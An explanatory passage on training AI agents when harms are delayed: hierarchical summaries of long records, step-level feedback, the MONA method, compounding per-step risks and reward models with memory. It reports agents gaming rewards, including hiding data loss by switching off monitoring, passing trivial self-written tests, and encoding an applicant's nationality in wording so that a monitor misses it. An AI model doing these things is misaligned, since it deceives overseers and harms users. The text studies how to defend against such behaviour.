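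To test the results, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6, and more than 15% received a 5. Some human summaries received the same scores, but on average people's summaries were much better. The model could process only about 2,000 tokens at a time. Current models can process far more, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest, but evaluators still need hours to read a novel.

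The mistakes are more relevant to delayed harm. Whole-book summaries received significantly lower ratings than any of the smaller tasks, because errors from every level ended up in the final summary. Training treated each summary as a separate run and passed no reward between them, so a summary of chapter 2 earned the same reward whether or not it left out something that mattered in chapter 20.

Sometimes a part made sense only in context. In *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand. The model took this for a marriage proposal, but the rest of the chapter shows it was an invitation to dance. Wu and colleagues also mention mystery novels, in which an early detail may prove important only at the end, and stories in which love or resentment builds through details too minor for any chapter summary.

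Summaries of agent logs can have the same problems. A summary of the server's first ten steps might describe the deletion as "freed disk space", so a person who later reads about the lost data would not connect it to the deletion. If an agent makes fifty small disclosures of private data, the summary of each part may omit the few in that part, and the final summary would mention none. The designer could require every summary to list irreversible actions and count disclosures, so that the next level of summaries can include the total. An evaluator who doubts a statement can also trace it back through the tree to the original text.

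Some work is hard to split. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what came before. METR's time horizons therefore measure the kind of work for which judging the parts separately is least informative.

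### Scoring every step

A tree of summaries shortens what people read, whereas step-level feedback keeps the original record and scores each step separately. Outcome-level feedback scores only the result.

A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4. Outcome-level feedback rewards that answer, while step-level feedback marks the method as wrong. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues compared the two kinds of feedback on school maths problems and found that both led to similar rates of wrong answers, but getting the reasoning right required step-level feedback or a reward model that imitated it. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues found that step-level feedback gave better results than outcome-level feedback on harder competition problems.

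An agent's steps are harder to score. A teacher can see that crossing out the sixes is wrong without knowing what the pupil does next, but whether deleting the backups is a mistake depends on what later happens to the disk. An evaluator can forecast the consequences, or a program can run the agent onwards from that step and score the step by the results. The second approach scales well because it needs no human judges, but the step's score then depends on somebody measuring the outcome correctly.

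How much feedback helps also depends on how far past each step it covers. In the 2026 experiments by Yeo and colleagues, scoring every step by what happened next helped agents much less than choosing a few steps after learning how the run had failed.

An agent may still learn a harmful plan even when the score for each step looks accurate, because ordinary reinforcement learning adds the scores up. Suppose the server agent can switch off disk monitoring at step 30, so that the data loss never appears in the log. Evaluators find this slightly odd and take off 1 point.

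| What the agent does | Total score from evaluators |
|---|---|
| Keeps the backups, leaves monitoring on | 0 |
| Keeps the backups, switches monitoring off | −1 |
| Deletes the backups, leaves monitoring on | 2 − 20 = −18 |
| Deletes the backups, switches monitoring off | 2 − 1 = +1 |

Neither action benefits the agent on its own, but together they give the highest score. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) call this multi-step reward hacking, where the agent earns a high total through an undesired plan that needs at least two steps. Evaluators disapproved of switching off the monitoring, but the agent learned to do it anyway because of the reward it gained elsewhere.

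### Training each step on approval alone

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It removes the link between the steps in training. For each action, the agent receives

immediate reward + approval

where approval is an evaluator's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Training makes actions with a higher sum more likely and ignores all rewards from later steps, which amounts to a discount factor of 0 between steps. The evaluator, not the learning algorithm, has to think ahead.

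In the server example, switching off the monitoring now earns −1 and leaving it on earns 0, so the agent leaves it on. It gains nothing from a later loss going unseen. Farquhar and colleagues prove more generally that an agent trained with MONA can raise the quantity that training maximises only through the current step's situation, reward and approval, whereas an ordinary agent can do so by influencing any later situation or reward. The MONA agent still has an incentive to make the evaluator overrate the current action.

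The researchers tested MONA in three settings. In each, ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA used the same rewards, and only MONA ignored later ones.

**Writing tests and then code.** Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another model scored whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. For example, if the problem was to decide whether a triangle has two equal sides, a model could cheat by writing ten correct tests in which the answer is always yes, and then a program that always answers yes, which would pass them all.

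The reward for the tests had a tenth of the weight of the reward for the code. If the model's code passed 60% of a thorough set of tests, the model would earn 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7 points in total, compared with 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 for trivial tests. Under MONA, the tests earn 0.1 either way, so training does not favour the trivial ones. In the experiment, ordinary training produced simple tests and high rewards, but the programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. MONA produced lower rewards but better programs.

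The same model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based on the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

With ordinary training, the model learned to pass on the applicant's nationality through its tone. For a Welsh applicant who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113, it wrote of "a very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed only the nationality to English, it wrote that the applicant had "very little disposable income". The monitor almost never flagged the rewritten text. Changing the nationality label greatly reduced the performance of the models with ordinary training, but made little difference to those trained with MONA, which did about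 as well as possible without using nationality.

**Pushing a block past a camera.** In a small grid world, an agent had to push one of two blocks into a hole. It earned 1 point per block and lost 0.01 points per step, and the run ended when a camera saw a block go in. An agent that planned far enough ahead pushed one block in front of the camera, then pushed both into the hole. An agent trained with MONA did not do this. The researchers calculated approval from how an honest agent would do, then added random errors. Small errors did little harm. With larger errors, the agent had to take more of the later rewards into account to finish the task, but within some range it still finished without cheating.

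These settings are artificial. The first two have only two steps each, and the researchers told the programming model to act like a bad programmer so that it had room to improve. In a fourth setting, two agents bid against each other in auctions. Under ordinary training, the agents explored ways of colluding but did not settle on any, so there was no lasting collusion for MONA to prevent.

### Where the approval comes from

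The protection depends on evaluators not using the results of the agent's actions. In another version of the loan experiment, a fixed copy of the model completed each application, and the approval depended on the copy's decision. The model learned to signal the nationality to the copy, and the cheating returned even though training still excluded later rewards.

Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of ways to obtain approval, listed here roughly from the safest to the least safe.

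| How the evaluator arrives at the approval | Drawback |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether the action would help the evaluator finish the task personally | Rules out plans the evaluator could not carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | Misses benefits and harms the evaluator can't foresee |
| Asks better forecasters, such as a prediction market | Forecasters may predict a high reward without mentioning that the agent will get it by cheating |
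| Finishes the task personally in a simulation | The agent may steer the evaluator into completing a cheat |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulation | The agent can learn any cheat that works in the simulation |
| Lets the agent finish the task in reality | The same as ordinary reinforcement learning |

They expect the second way will often be the right one, and they used it in their main experiments. Hindsight ratings based on simulated outcomes belong further down the table, but they address deception within a single reply, which MONA can't prevent.

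The same limit applies to any cheat that fits into one step. In the programming task, for example, the model could write code that recognises each test and returns the expected output. The designer therefore has to choose steps short enough that an evaluator can judge each one accurately and none can do unacceptable damage. A command that permanently deletes data is a single step however short the steps are, so it needs approval before the agent runs it.

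### What foresight costs

An agent trained with MONA will almost always earn less measured reward than one trained on the whole run. Some of the lost reward would have come from cheating, which doesn't benefit the user, but some would have come from good plans that people don't recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37 in the 2016 match between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. Top players first thought the move was a blunder and later considered it brilliant, so evaluators would probably have disapproved of it in advance.

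An agent trained with MONA can still outperform people. If evaluators rate each action by how well an expert would do from the resulting situation, and judge this correctly, an agent that always chooses the best-rated action will do at least as well overall as the expert, and often better. If the evaluators could judge by how well a perfect player would do, the agent would play perfectly.

A designer can also train an agent on the rewards of the next few steps and use approval for everything after that. This usually makes agents more capable and more likely to cheat, but not always. Farquhar and colleagues construct a small example in which an agent that considers one step earns 91 points and one that considers two steps loses 91.

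In January 2025, "MONA: Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval Can Mitigate Multi-step Reward Hacking" did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, because those systems could do only limited damage and developers could usually detect and correct cheating. It made an exception for cases where even rare hidden failures would be intolerable and nobody trusts the monitor to catch them.

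MONA also makes the agent more dependent on evaluators' forecasts, which is a drawback when harm is delayed. An evaluator who thinks a disk failure unlikely will approve of deleting the backups, so the agent learns to delete them. If the disk later fails, ordinary training would pass the loss back to the deletion, provided the loss appeared in the scores. MONA doesn't pass later losses back to earlier steps, which is also how it protects against plans that exploit evaluators.

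Even then, the agent has no reason to switch off the monitoring, so the log shows the data loss. The designer can find it in an audit and, before the next round of training, tell evaluators how often disks fail.

### Safe steps and a dangerous run

Suppose a company lets its server agent take any step with less than a 2% risk of losing data. The agent takes 20 steps, each with a risk of 1%. Every step passes, but the chance that at least one of them goes wrong is

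1 − 0.99²⁰ = 18%

if the risks are independent. To keep the risk of the whole run below 2%, the company would have to limit each of the 20 steps to about 0.1%. With 1,000 steps, the limit would be 0.002% per step. No evaluator can tell such small risks apart by looking at a clip, so the company would need failure statistics from many runs.

The calculation also depends on whether the failures share a cause. If all 20 steps are dangerous only because the same disk might be faulty, and the disk has a 1% chance of being faulty, the whole run may carry a risk of just 1%. Someone who judges the steps separately can't tell whether the risks are shared or independent.

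The company could instead set a limit for the run and show evaluators how much of it the agent has used. Two steps at 1% each bring the total to 1.99%, so the evaluator would have to refuse the third. Evaluators would still need this running total under MONA, which trains each step only on the approval given to that step. If they approve each step without considering the earlier ones, the agent will learn to take all 20.

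### Four ways to put the judgements together

The designer also has to decide how to combine the judgements of the parts into a judgement of the whole. The table applies four methods to three cases. The first case is the run of 20 risky steps. In the second, the agent does 20 useful things worth 1 point each and causes one loss of 18 points. In the third, there are two copies of the data, and two evaluators each approve deleting one copy because the other still exists.

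| Method | 20 small risks | One large loss among gains | Two deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the parts | Adds up to 20%, above the limit | +2, looks acceptable | 0, looks harmless |
| Worst part | 1%, looks acceptable | −18, caught | 0, looks harmless |
| Separate judgement of the whole | Caught if the evaluator adds up the risks | Caught if the evaluator notices the loss | Caught if the evaluator connects the deletions |
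| Reward model with memory | Can learn to catch it | Can learn to catch it | Can learn to catch it |

Reinforcement learning usually adds up the scores of the parts, which suits harms that build up independently. When the risks are small, adding their percentages is accurate enough. If each step's score is the logarithm of its chance of going well, the sum is exactly the logarithm of the chance that the whole run goes well. But a sum also lets many small gains make up for a serious loss. This is appropriate only if the gains are worth the loss, which comparisons of short clips often fail to show.

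Scoring a run by its worst part prevents this trade. It suits rules that the agent must never break, such as a ban on deleting the last copy of the data. But it ignores how often a problem occurs, so a run with fifty small disclosures gets the same score as a run with one.

Neither method can detect the problem with the two deletions, because both methods start from the scores for the individual parts, which are 0. An evaluator judging the second deletion could catch the problem if the screen showed the server's current state, with the first copy already gone. In the example, both evaluators saw the server as it was before either deletion, which can easily happen when several agents work at once.

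A separate judgement of the whole run can take such combinations into account. In July 2026, OpenAI turned to reviewing sequences of an agent's actions. There is also evidence that whole results can look worse than their parts suggest. METR found that agents perform substantially worse when it scores their work as a whole instead of with automatic checks, and the book summaries got lower ratings than their parts. As with any long clip, judging the whole run takes more of the evaluator's time, and a single judgement does little to show which step to change.

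### Reward models that remember

A reward model with memory could make some of these whole-run judgements automatically. An ordinary reward model scores each step from the current situation and action. One with memory also keeps a record of what has happened so far:

new memory = f(old memory, situation, action)

score of the step = g(new memory)

Training adjusts both functions, f and g, to fit the evaluators' judgements. For the disclosures, the memory could come to count them, so that the first gets no penalty and the fiftieth gets a large one. For the two deletions, it could record that one copy has gone, so that deleting the other gets a large penalty.

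In 2022, Early and colleagues developed reward models with memory that learn from judgements of whole trajectories. *Preference Transformer* (2023) uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to score each step in light of earlier ones and weight some steps more than others. A reward model built from a language model can do something similar for any text it can read at once.

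A reward model with memory can represent a cumulative harm, but it still has to learn the harm from examples. If evaluators see only five-step clips, none of their judgements will reflect fifty disclosures, so the model can't learn the rising penalty. The agent also needs a record of its earlier actions. Otherwise it can't tell the first disclosure from the fiftieth and will treat them alike, whatever the penalty. Memory that resets with each run can't capture a harm that builds up over many runs.

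### Approval in advance or judgement by results

Leike and colleagues and Farquhar and colleagues disagree about who should think ahead. Leike and colleagues want people to judge outcomes and let the learning algorithm work out which actions led to them. People then don't need to know how to do the task. If they judge actions instead, as with approval, they need a rough idea of the best approach, and the agent will typically not get far beyond it. Leike and colleagues want AI systems to find creative solutions, and give Move 37 as an example.

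Farquhar and colleagues accept that approval may rule out such moves. They object that in Go, the rules determine exactly who has won, while most real tasks have no such reliable measure. If people can't follow a plan and the result looks good, they may not be able to tell whether the plan is brilliant or exploits a flaw in how they judge results.

The disagreement therefore depends largely on how well people can judge and predict the outcome. Judging by results makes sense for a program with thorough tests that the agent can't change, but approval makes more sense if the agent can influence what evaluators see, as in the loan experiment. For the server, a designer could let evaluators approve or refuse every irreversible action, and use ordinary rewards for routine work that is easy to check and undo.

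If the harm comes after the run ends, the results will look fine when they are judged. With approval, an evaluator can at least object at step 5, but only if they know that disks fail. One way to improve evaluators' forecasts is to show them what happened after similar actions in earlier runs. This makes approval depend partly on outcomes again and brings back some of the risk that MONA is meant to remove, since a plan whose damage is hidden will also look good in those records. The risk should be smaller if evaluators approve an action only when they understand why it worked, but none of the MONA experiments tested this.
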